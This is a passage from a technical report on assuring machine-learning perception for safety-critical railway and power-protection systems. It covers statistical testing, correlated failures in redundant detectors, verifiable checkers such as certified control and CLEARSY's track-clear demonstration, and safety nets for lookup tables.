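Simulation may provide enough test encounters, because a computer can run millions of them. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, but said that doubt then shifts to other parts of the argument. These include the test harness, which is the software that feeds situations to the system, and the oracle, which is the rule that decides whether an answer was right. If the oracle counts an obstacle as found even when the detector reports it too late for the train to stop, it will repeat that mistake however many tests are run.

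The simulated situations also have to occur in realistic proportions, or engineers have to weight them as above. Most importantly, the detector has to respond to simulated images as it does to real ones. Engineers can best check this by rebuilding real encounters in the simulator and comparing outcomes case by case instead of by average score. The comparison should include encounters in which the detector failed on the real track, because if the simulator turns those misses into detections, engineers will underestimate how often the detector fails.

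The zero-failure rule applies to this check too. If engineers rebuild 1,000 representative encounters in the simulator and the outcomes agree every time, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 encounters would come out differently. In the worst case, the detector finds the obstacle in the simulator but misses it on the railway in all of those encounters. A miss probability of 0.3 per cent is 2,500 times the freight train's budget, and a billion more simulated runs would not lower this limit.

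To claim more, engineers need to explain why the simulator is accurate, as well as record how often it agrees with reality. They are more likely to find an explanation in power protection, where a relay receives a few voltages and currents that follow known circuit equations, and where they can replay recordings of real faults. Overloaded sensors and unusual switching events still need separate checks. Camera images depend on rain, dirt, reflections and many different surfaces, and the safe.trAIn project found no convincing way to close the gap between synthetic and real images. Simulation is therefore better for finding an obstacle detector's failures, which engineers can confirm on a real track, than for proving that they are rare.

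### The coupon-collector test

Gleirscher and colleagues at the University of Bremen have proposed a statistical test for types of obstacle that a neural network fails to recognise. They wanted an alternative to counting misses in a random sample, because confirming a very small error probability that way requires too many images. They cite an estimate of 10¹³ samples for a misclassification probability of 10⁻¹².

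The test is based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect at least one coupon of every type. With ten equally common types, the average is about 29 draws. Adding an eleventh type that makes up 1 in 10,000 coupons raises the average to about 10,000, because the rare type alone takes that many draws on average to appear.

In the Bremen test, the coupons are classes of images that the network recognises as obstacles. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other without the network's output ever leaving "obstacle". The procedure has four steps:

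1. Engineers analyse the trained network mathematically to identify its classes.
2. They draw random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared at least once. They repeat this many times to estimate how common each class is and how many draws a complete collection takes. If a substantial number of images fit no class, they retrain the network and start again.
3. They suppose that one more class exists, consisting of obstacles that the network reports as a clear track, and assume a probability for it. From this they calculate how much longer they would have to draw to find it almost certainly.
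4. They carry out the additional draws. If no image of the supposed class appears, they conclude, at the chosen level of confidence, that the original set of classes is complete.

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* that engineers must consider the network's internal structure to justify that a test has covered it thoroughly. This is an advantage over treating the network as a black box, since a class that rarely appears in the draws may point to a gap in the data.

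However, the analysis does not reduce the number of images needed. The chance of never drawing a class with probability p in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression that gives the zero-failure rule. Engineers still need about 2.5 million independent draws to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an undiscovered class that makes up 1.2 in a million obstacle images. If they assume a more common class, they need fewer draws but cannot rule out rarer ones with the same confidence.

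The test also depends heavily on the database. The draws have to be independent, and obstacles have to appear in the database about as often as on the railway. If it contains no pictures of overturned trailers, no number of draws will reveal that the network misses them. The classes are also hard to identify, because the method replaces parts of the network with smooth approximations, and engineers would have to show that the approximation has the same classes as the real network.

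Gleirscher and colleagues combine several detectors, so no single network has to meet the whole budget. Their calculation uses a miss probability of 0.04 for each detector. By the zero-failure rule, 75 independent encounters without a miss would support that figure, provided that the detectors do not fail on the same obstacles.

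## Combine several detectors without assuming independence

A detector that misses 4 per cent of obstacles is far too unreliable for a driverless train, but several of them may be good enough together if they miss different obstacles. Engineers call each complete path from sensor to decision a channel. Extra channels protect well against random hardware faults, since a fault in one camera does not cause a fault in another, but less well against weaknesses that the channels share, such as poor performance in the dark.

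### Voting rules

A component called a voter combines the channels' answers into one decision. Suppose each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of situations where the track is clear. The table shows how different voting rules perform if the channels err independently, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another.

| Voting rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms on a clear track |
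|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 1% |
| Two channels, either can stop the train | 0.16% | 2.0% |
| Two channels, both must report the obstacle | 7.8% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, two must report the obstacle | 0.47% | 0.03% |
| Six channels, any one can stop the train | 0.0000004% | 5.9% |

If any channel can stop the train, each extra channel reduces misses and adds false alarms. If all channels must agree before the train stops, the effect is reversed. A majority vote among three channels produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single channel, but it misses about three times as many obstacles as two channels that can each stop the train.

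A railway can usually let any channel stop the train, because standing still is normally safe. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports that Swedish State Railways applied this principle around Gothenburg, where two separately written programs controlled signals and points, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. A utility has a harder choice because a power line has no such safe state. It can let either of two relays trip the breaker, which improves dependability, or require both to agree, which improves security.

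Engineers abbreviate these rules with terms such as "2oo3" (two out of three), but they do not all use the notation the same way. Gleirscher and colleagues write "2oo2" for two channels that must agree that the track is clear. Others would call this "1oo2", because one channel is enough to stop the train. A safety case should therefore state what happens when the channels disagree.

### The Bremen calculation

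Gleirscher and colleagues made an early calculation of the hazard rate of such a system for the driverless freight train described earlier. The basic module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network and the other conventional image processing, although the design also allows two differently trained networks. The module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does.

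The complete detector has three modules with different training and different image-processing software. The train brakes unless all three report a clear track, so it runs into an obstacle unawares only if all six channels miss it. With a miss probability of 4 per cent per channel and two demands a day, the calculation is as follows:

1. Both channels of a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16 per cent.
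2. A single module therefore has a hazard rate of (2/24) × 0.0016 = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 1,300 times the THR of 10⁻⁷.
3. Three modules together have a hazard rate of (2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, about 290 times below the THR.

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for the second step, which does not match its inputs. This is close to the result for one demand a day instead of two. The error does not affect the final result. Two modules would reach 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is still over the limit, so the design needs its third module.

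The calculation gives no rate for needless stops because its model generates only obstacles and degraded images, not clear track. If each of the six channels independently raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the train would stop needlessly about once per week of continuous running.

The result applies only up to 120 km/h, because Peleska and colleagues know of no reliable published failure probabilities for cameras on faster trains. They consider it infeasible at present to assure the safety of driverless high-speed passenger trains. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a defence only against random hardware faults. They therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which allows a safety case to account for errors that remain after training.

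### A test of independence based on pixels

Engineers can multiply the six probabilities only if the misses are independent. Bad weather threatens this assumption because it affects every camera at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel of a module to recognise such conditions, because consecutive images look identical and shapeless in dense fog and resemble white noise in a snowstorm. The train makes an emergency stop when this happens, so the final formula contains no term for weather. This may work in dense fog, but in light mist or low sun the images could pass the check and still be too poor to show a fallen tree.

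For all other conditions, the paper proposes a statistical test. For every test image, engineers record the pixels that an algorithm identifies as essential to each channel's output. They then apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for a relationship between two sets of observations, to the pixels from both channels. If the test finds a relationship, they retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, they treat the channels' misses as independent.

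That conclusion does not follow. One channel might rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on the break it makes in the line of the rails. Their essential pixels would differ, but both channels could fail on a dark night. The test might also reject good detectors. When a tree is in view, two channels that work properly should both use pixels that show it, so their essential pixels should be related. Finally, finding no relationship does not prove that there is none, especially if both channels are right about most of the images.

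Counting the obstacles that both channels miss is more direct. If the channels were independent and each had a miss probability of 4 per cent, both would miss about 16 obstacles in 10,000 staged encounters.

### Six channels with the same weakness

An invented example shows how much the combined miss probability depends on independence. Suppose 4 per cent of demands arise in hard situations, such as low sun. Each channel misses 90 per cent of obstacles in these situations and 0.42 per cent in all others. Its average miss probability is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.0042, or about 4 per cent.

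In a hard situation, the probability that all six channels miss an obstacle is 0.9⁶ = 0.53. The system therefore misses 0.04 × 0.53, or about 2.1 per cent, of all obstacles, with easy situations adding almost nothing. The hazard rate is (2/24) × 0.021 = 1.8 × 10⁻³ per hour, or one hazard every 565 hours. This rate is almost 18,000 times the THR.

| Channels, any of which can stop the train | Hazards per hour if independent | Hazards per hour with shared hard situations |
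|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| 6 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |

Six channels would not even halve the number of misses compared with one. Meeting the THR would take 99 channels of this kind, or six if hard situations were rarer than one in 440,000 demands. Tests of individual channels would not reveal the problem, because each channel has the expected average miss rate, but testing two channels on the same obstacles would reveal it quickly. Both would miss about 324 of 10,000 obstacles, instead of the 16 expected if they failed independently.

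### Why separate development is not enough

The channels in this example do not influence one another. Within each kind of situation, their misses are independent, and the dependence arises only because some situations are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They gave each input a difficulty, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For two programs, their result is:

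probability that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. In the railway example, the first term is 0.16 per cent and the second is about 3.08 per cent, which add up to the 3.24 per cent of obstacles that both channels miss. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, which means that every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

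They also calculated how shared difficulty affects majority voting. In one hypothetical case, programs failed on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but with the assumed spread of difficulty, reaching that level took 17 programs. Adding programs can even make a majority vote worse if there are inputs on which most programs fail. In the railway example, a majority vote among three channels misses 3.89 per cent of obstacles, and one among five misses 3.97 per cent.

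Separate teams that use similar methods are likely to find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, therefore considered teams that use deliberately different methods. The covariance then replaces the variance. It is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both methods and negative if situations hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, two channels fail together less often than independence would predict. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same conclusion for hardware in varying environments.

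Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 4 per cent of obstacles on average, as in the example above, but the situations that are hard for one are never hard for the other. Together they miss 0.032 per cent, a fifth of the figure for independent channels. That is still 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ hazards per hour, about 270 times the THR, so two such channels would not be sufficient even with very favourable diversity.

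### Experiments with separately written programs

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple antimissile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests.

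Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such tests if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together. The common faults appeared at both universities, so separate locations did not prevent them. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability gain from multiple versions may be smaller than the independence assumption predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

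Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from one mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, but the average would have been below one if failures were independent.

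### Shared errors between neural networks

These experiments concern programs with explicit rules, but trained models also share errors. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) provides the measurement closest to obstacle detection. It compares a camera detector with a LiDAR detector, which measures distance with laser pulses, on the same 187,544 labelled objects from road traffic. The last column below gives the product of the two individual miss rates.

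| Distance | Camera missed | LiDAR missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| 0 to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

The LiDAR detector missed 58 per cent of the objects that the camera detector missed, and 19 per cent of those that the camera detector found. Distance explains part of this difference, because faraway objects are harder for both sensors to detect. But distance cannot be the only cause, because joint misses were more common than independence would predict within every distance band. Both detectors missed 37.1 per cent of pedestrians.

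The miss rates are high partly because Cao and colleagues counted every labelled object, including hidden and distant ones, and required a fairly accurate position. These rates do not predict how often a train would miss an obstacle. Cao and colleagues also did not examine weather or lighting, which could cause more shared failures.

Models that use the same kind of input appear to share even more errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

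For two channels that each miss 4 per cent of obstacles, the probability that both miss an obstacle is 0.0016 plus 0.0384 times the correlation between their misses. The table applies this formula to the measured correlations. The value for camera and LiDAR is derived from Cao and colleagues' overall figures.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Obstacles both channels would miss |
|---|---|---|
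| Independence | 0 | 0.16% |
| Camera and LiDAR detectors | 0.40 | 1.7% |
| Vision-language models from different families | 0.53 | 2.2% |
| Vision-language models from the same family | 0.67 | 2.7% |
| The invented railway example | 0.80 | 3.2% |

Correlations can change with the task and the miss rate, so these figures give only a rough idea of the size of the problem. The invented example is more pessimistic than the measurements, but even a correlation of 0.40 makes joint misses about ten times as common as they would be if the detectors were independent.

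*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. If this also applies to detectors, an upgrade could reduce each channel's miss rate while increasing the share of its misses that other channels also make.

### How far different kinds of diversity help

Training several networks differently is the cheapest remedy, but the evidence suggests that it helps only partly. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used twelve language models to write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs from different models achieved 44 per cent of the reliability gain expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when all five came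 from one model.

Disagreement between models is also an unreliable sign of error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) studied classifiers that judge claims from the internal activity of language models. A second classifier disagreed with only about two fifths of the better classifier's mistakes, so comparing their answers could not reveal the rest. A voter that checks for disagreement between two obstacle detectors likewise misses the errors they share.

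Combining different types of sensor helps more, provided that they depend on different physical effects. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that fog and rain impair both LiDAR and cameras. Radar is largely immune to poor light and copes well with bad weather, but reflections can create false targets. In fog, a camera and a radar are therefore more likely to compensate for each other's weaknesses than a camera and a LiDAR. Sensors on the same train may still share a mounting, clock or power supply, and vibration or heat can disturb the calibration of several at once.

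*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses the term functional diversity for subsystems that differ as much as possible in their inputs, principles and technology. A railway could combine a camera on the train with a radar fixed beside a level crossing. The radar would have a clear view of the crossing even if a curve blocked the camera's view, but it would protect only that crossing. In power protection, a second relay could compare the currents at both ends of the line instead of calculating impedance. But both relays may fail if they take their current measurements from the same overloaded sensor.

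Diversity also has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately developed software for its 777 aircraft because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps engineers find mistakes in the requirements, which could otherwise affect every version.

Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how removing faults makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. This might happen to two detectors if their teams retrain them on the same set of missed obstacles, so after each retraining the teams should again measure how often both detectors miss the same obstacle.

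### Measured joint misses and an allowance for common causes

Engineers should test all channels on the same obstacles at the same time and record which channels miss each one. They can then group the results by conditions to see where the misses coincide. They can also introduce faults deliberately. Possenti and colleagues provide 94 software routines that add simulated faults to recorded camera, LiDAR and radar data at four levels of severity. The routines are for road vehicles, but a railway team could use the same approach to simulate dirt or misalignment in several channels at once and count the joint misses.

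Some shared failures will remain, and the hazard calculation needs a term for them. A common-cause failure is the failure of several channels because of one event or condition. A simple way to allow for it, called the beta-factor method, assumes that a fixed share, β, of each channel's failures affects all channels. The joint miss probability is then roughly β times the miss probability of one channel, plus the much smaller product for independent misses. For six channels that each miss 4 per cent, the results are:

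| Share of misses common to all channels | Hazards per hour | Compared with the THR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times below |
| 0.003% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | equal |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 330 times above |
| 10% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,300 times above |

The Bremen design thus meets its target only if the other five channels also miss in no more than 3 of every 100,000 cases that one channel misses. To support this with 95 per cent confidence under the zero-failure rule, engineers would need to observe 100,000 misses by one channel, none of them shared by all five others. A channel that misses 4 per cent of the time would need 2.5 million encounters to produce that many misses, the same number needed to test the whole detector as a single unit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly argue that experiments cannot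 justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low.

Better channels have the same problem. If β were 1 per cent, a miss probability of 1.2 in 10,000 per channel would meet the THR, and 25,000 encounters without a miss would support that probability. But confirming that β is no higher than 1 per cent would take about 300 misses, which would require 2.5 million encounters at that miss probability.

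Engineers can reduce the testing if they know which common causes to look for. For example, the low sun behind a wet overhead wire described earlier occurs in 1 of every 10,000 demands. Even if this condition is allowed the entire error budget, all six channels together may miss no more than 1.2 per cent of obstacles under it. About 250 independent encounters staged in low sun, without a joint miss, would support that claim. Each further cause needs its own tests and share of the budget. To cover unidentified causes, engineers have to reserve part of the budget and give physical reasons why a single condition is unlikely to defeat every channel.

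## Put a verifiable check between the model and the safety action

Confirming that several detectors rarely miss the same obstacle takes about as much testing as confirming that one detector rarely misses any. Engineers can avoid much of that testing by having a simple conventional component, called a checker, verify the model's answer before the train or relay acts on it. The safety case then depends mainly on the checker, which engineers can specify, review and test like other safety software.

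The approach suits problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm them takes seconds. Unlike an extra channel in a vote, a checker doesn't look for an answer of its own.

### The track-clear demonstration

The International Union of Railways (UIC) commissioned a demonstration of this idea from CLEARSY, a French company that develops safety-critical systems. As Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, explains, the model doesn't look for obstacles. It looks for clear track, and the train may go only as far as the checker can confirm. The system works in four steps:

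1. A neural network called a U-Net, which assigns each pixel of an image to a class, marks the path of the track in an image from the front camera.
2. The checker looks for the edges of the rails in an image from a second camera. It searches only along the lines that the model proposed, so it needs no method of its own for finding a track in a picture.
3. The checker tests whether the lines could be two parallel rails 1,435 mm apart, the standard gauge, with curves and slopes that a railway would allow.
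4. If the path passes, the checker calculates how far it extends and reports that distance as clear. Otherwise it reports zero.

CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached about 90 per cent accuracy. A badly drawn path should fail the geometric test, and the train then brakes. The same accuracy would be far too low for an obstacle detector whose misses lead directly to collisions. The second camera also helps to reveal hardware faults, because a path from one camera fits the other's image only if both cameras work and point in the right direction.

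The safety property is that the reported distance must always be shorter than the actual length of clear track. It doesn't require the model to find the track at all. A checker that always reported zero would satisfy it, although the train would never move. Henon bases the property on four smaller claims:

- Any path that the checker accepts is clear track.
- The formulas for the distance are right.
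- The checker's code implements the formulas correctly.
- The computer executes the code correctly, even if its memory suffers a random error.

Engineers have good methods for the last two. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes how developers wrote the checker with the B method and ran it on a safety-grade computer. The B method uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. The paper does not address full certification, and Henon presents the system as a proof of concept.

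The formulas need a margin for measurement error. In a camera image, the gap between the rails is inversely proportional to distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the gap is 2,000 × 1.435 ÷ distance in metres, or about 29 pixels at 100 metres and 5.7 at 500 metres. If the checker measures the gap at 500 metres one pixel too small, it calculates a distance of 605 metres, which would violate the safety property. Henon acknowledges that the cameras, which have no zoom, are inaccurate at long range.

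The design handles poor visibility better than an obstacle detector does. When the checker cannot find the rails, it reports zero, so darkness causes a delay rather than a possible collision.

CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) concludes that safety relies solely on the checker. That conclusion holds only if every path the checker accepts is clear. No proof about the code can establish this, because it depends on what can appear on a railway.

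### Certified control

Henon credits the idea to Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, who developed it for driverless cars in *Certified Control* (2021). They wanted a safety monitor that was simple enough to verify, prevented collisions in a wide range of conditions, and avoided needless interventions. They argued that a monitor with its own perception system could not meet all three requirements.

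Snow makes a simple check difficult to design because snowflakes reflect some of a LiDAR sensor's laser pulses. A simple monitor could brake whenever the share of reflections from nearby exceeded a fixed threshold. A low threshold would make the car stop for snowfall, while a high one might let it hit a motorcycle. A monitor that could tell snowflakes from motorcycles would need complex software that is hard to verify.

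Jackson and colleagues therefore leave this task to the main controller, which can use any algorithm, including machine learning. The controller removes the reflections that it attributes to snow and sends the remaining measurements to the checker as evidence that the road is clear. They call this evidence a certificate. In the full design, the sensor signs its data electronically so that the controller can select measurements but cannot invent them. The checker then tests three conditions:

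- **Distance:** no remaining measurement is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the measurements reach all four edges of the space that the car will pass through.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring measurements are below a set size.

Each measurement shows that a laser pulse travelled to that point without hitting anything. If the three conditions hold, any object within the stopping distance that is wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one of these pulses. Jackson and colleagues proved this by hand and confirmed the central step by computer for up to 100 points.

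They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The checker accepted a clear path through the confetti. They then altered the controller so that it mistook the branches for snow and removed them from the measurements. The checker rejected the certificate because of the resulting gap. The checker had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries.

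The guarantee covers only obstacles above a minimum size, which grows with distance. If a LiDAR sensor's rows are 0.1 degrees apart, the vertical gap between them is 17 cm at 100 metres but 1.2 metres at 700 metres. On a main line, a person lying on the track could fit between two rows at the distance where the train has to start braking.

Jackson and colleagues also built a camera-based check for road lanes that closely resembles the railway demonstration. It tests whether the proposed lane lines are parallel and correctly spaced, and whether they match edges in the image. The researchers consider it less trustworthy than the LiDAR check because a pixel on its own provides no physical evidence about the space ahead. In one experiment, they raised one of two strips of tape above the floor. The strips still looked like a plausible lane in the camera image, and only a further check with LiDAR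 revealed that one was off the floor.

### Obstacles that leave the rails visible

Henon's argument assumes that only clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart in front of the train. A car across both rails would interrupt the lines, so the checker would report a shorter distance or zero, but many obstacles hide neither rail.

**Small obstacles.** Suppose a camera is mounted 3 metres above the rails, in the middle of the train, and a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide is standing between the rails 100 metres ahead. The person hides the ground behind them up to about 230 metres from the camera. With the camera described above, the rails appear about 12.4 pixels apart at that distance, and the person appears 10 pixels wide. The camera can therefore see both rails along the whole track, one on each side of the person. A camera mounted a metre to one side would lose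 sight of part of one rail, but it would still see both rails past a rock half a metre wide and 30 cm high.

The model might well end its path at the person, but the safety argument deliberately places no requirement on the model. If the model draws the path through the person, the rails are still in the right place, so the checker accepts the path.

A train is about 3 metres wide, so it extends roughly 0.8 metres beyond each rail. It can hit a lorry that has stopped just short of the track. It can also hit a branch hanging above the line. On level track, an object higher than the camera never hides the rails from the camera's view.

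**Approaching obstacles.** The check applies only to the moment the cameras take their images. A train that needs 700 metres to stop from 100 km/h takes about 50 seconds, and a car can drive onto a level crossing in that time. Human drivers have the same problem, so the safety case must rely on barriers, fences or other protection. An oncoming train is worse because both trains shorten the clear distance, so conventional train protection has to exclude that hazard.

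If the model proposes the wrong track, that track can still pass a geometric check, because neighbouring tracks also have the correct gauge. Henon notes that multiple tracks need further attention. The checker therefore also needs data on which route the points have set.

The demonstration provides evidence that the rails are visible and continuous, which helps detect large obstructions and missing track. To claim that the train's whole path is clear, engineers would have to add something like the LiDAR check, with a stated minimum obstacle size. CLEARSY (2026) describes another option, developed for the light train ECOTRAIN. A radar scans a section of track, compares the result with a reference radar image of that section, and sends trains a signal showing whether the section is clear before they arrive. This method could detect an object between the rails if the object changes the radar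 image enough.

### Safety nets

If a model has only a limited number of possible inputs, engineers can check all its answers before it enters service. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for simplified versions of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The original system looks up its advice in a large table computed in advance. Even a much reduced version of the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can store most of the information in far less space, but it gives the wrong advice for some entries.

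A safety net corrects these errors as follows:

1. Developers train the network on every entry in the table. They need no separate test data, because the network only has to memorise a known table.
2. They run the network on every entry and compare its advice with the table's.
3. They store each input for which the advice differs, together with the correct advice.
4. In service, the system looks for the input among the stored exceptions. It uses the network only if the input isn't there.

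| | Horizontal avoidance | Vertical avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct network answers | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored exceptions | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The network's accuracy affects only the size of the system. A less accurate network needs a longer list of exceptions, but the combined system still matches the table for every input in the table.

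Real distances and angles vary continuously, and the system rounds them to the nearest point in the table, but Christensen and colleagues have not extended the guarantee to the values in between. Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table's advice is safe, which needs its own argument. A production system would also be considerably larger, since the full version of the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion inputs for each part, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version.

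The method needs a reference answer for every input and few enough inputs to test them all. A table of braking distances could qualify, since 100 values each for speed, gradient, load and grip would give 100 million entries. The method cannot be used on camera images, because a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and nobody has a table of the right answers. The fault detectors described earlier also have too many possible inputs. They use 304 quantities, so even ten levels for each would give 10³⁰⁴ combinations.

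| Problem | Can a simple checker verify one answer? | Can engineers verify every answer in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rails in an image | Yes, from their geometry | No |
| Showing that the train's path is empty, from a camera | No known simple test | No |
| Showing that the path is empty, from LiDAR | Yes, above a minimum obstacle size | No |
| Reading a sign of a fixed shape | Yes, if the model has found the sign | No |
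| Reproducing a table with few variables | Yes, if the full table fits in memory | Yes |
| Detecting a fault on a power line | Partly, with a conventional relay element | No |

### A learned detector beside a conventional relay

In power protection, the natural checker is an element that uses a conventional measurement, such as current or impedance. PSRC recommends using machine learning to complement such methods instead of replacing them. One reason is that conventional relays tend to fail predictably, whereas learned detectors often perform poorly on signals unlike their training data. A utility can give a learned detector one of three limited roles:

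- **Advise.** The detector alerts an engineer, for example to a possible broken conductor, but has no connection to the breaker. The dependability and security of the automatic protection stay the same.
- **Block.** The relay decides when to trip, and the detector can only veto the trip. This improves security but reduces dependability, because the detector may also veto a necessary trip.
- **Trip with agreement.** The relay can still trip by itself. The detector can also trip the breaker, but only if a conventional element, set more sensitively than the relay, detects a disturbance too. This improves dependability by adding a second way to trip, at some cost in security.

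Consider a network with 1,000 faults and 10,000 harmless disturbances, such as switching operations. Suppose the relay misses 2 per cent of the faults and trips falsely on 0.1 per cent of the disturbances. The learned detector misses 1 per cent and responds falsely to 1 per cent. The sensitive element misses 0.5 per cent of the faults and responds to 10 per cent of the disturbances. If all errors are independent, the results are:

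| Role of the learned detector | Faults missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| None, or advice only | 20 | 10 |
| Can block the relay | 30 | 0.1 |
| Can trip if the sensitive element agrees | 0.3 | 20 |
| Can trip by itself | 0.2 | 110 |

The agreement rule avoids most of the extra false trips and keeps nearly all the gain in dependability. The best role depends on the hazards. A utility that fears a wildfire from an undetected fault may accept ten more false trips, while one with a strained network may prefer the blocking role.

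Independence is again the weak assumption. Oelhaf and colleagues point out in their review of the field that conventional relays rely on fixed thresholds designed for high fault currents. Solar plants and other sources connected through inverters often supply much less current. Suppose the 20 faults that the relay misses are all of this kind, and the sensitive element misses half of them. The agreement rule then misses at least 10 of the faults that the utility wanted the learned detector to catch, instead of 0.3, however good the detector is.

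Agreement with an unsuitable element can be almost useless for some faults. The unbalance rule that Oelhaf and colleagues used for comparison barely responds to three-phase faults, because these affect all conductors equally. The rule failed to detect 25.5 per cent of faults within 40 milliseconds. A learned detector that always needed the rule's agreement, on a line with no other relay, would have missed at least those faults.

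The learned detector may also fail completely on an unfamiliar network. In *EvEMTBench* (2026), a set of simulated tests for protection models, the reference detectors missed about 19 to 26 per cent of fault windows on two of the grids they were trained on. On unfamiliar types of grid, they reported a fault almost all the time. In a blocking role, such a detector would be useless but harmless, because it would almost never block the relay. In the agreement role, tripping would effectively depend on the sensitive element alone, and the 10,000 disturbances in the example would cause about 1,000 false trips. The benchmark measured false alarms only before and after faults, so detectors may respond differently to switching operations.

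### A person as the check

Human review of the sections a model flags protects much better against false alarms than against misses. Suppose a model examines 10,000 sections of rail, 20 of which are cracked. It correctly flags 18 of them, along with 100 healthy sections. An engineer who inspects all 118 can dismiss the false alarms but will miss the two cracked sections among the other 9,882.

Random inspections would help only a little. If the engineer also examined 500 of the unflagged sections, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two cracks. To protect against misses, the railway needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the model, such as regular ultrasonic inspection of every section.

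Time also limits what a reviewer can do. Boucault and colleagues distinguish a thorough analysis, for which a railway can bring in several specialists, from a quick decision that depends on the people and tools at hand. They ask whether operators need safe tools unrelated to machine learning to judge a model's output. If an obstacle detector raises an alarm on a train travelling at 100 km/h, a ten-second review would use up almost 280 metres of braking distance. It is safer for the train to brake immediately and the operator to decide afterwards whether it may continue. A relay must trip far too quickly for any review.

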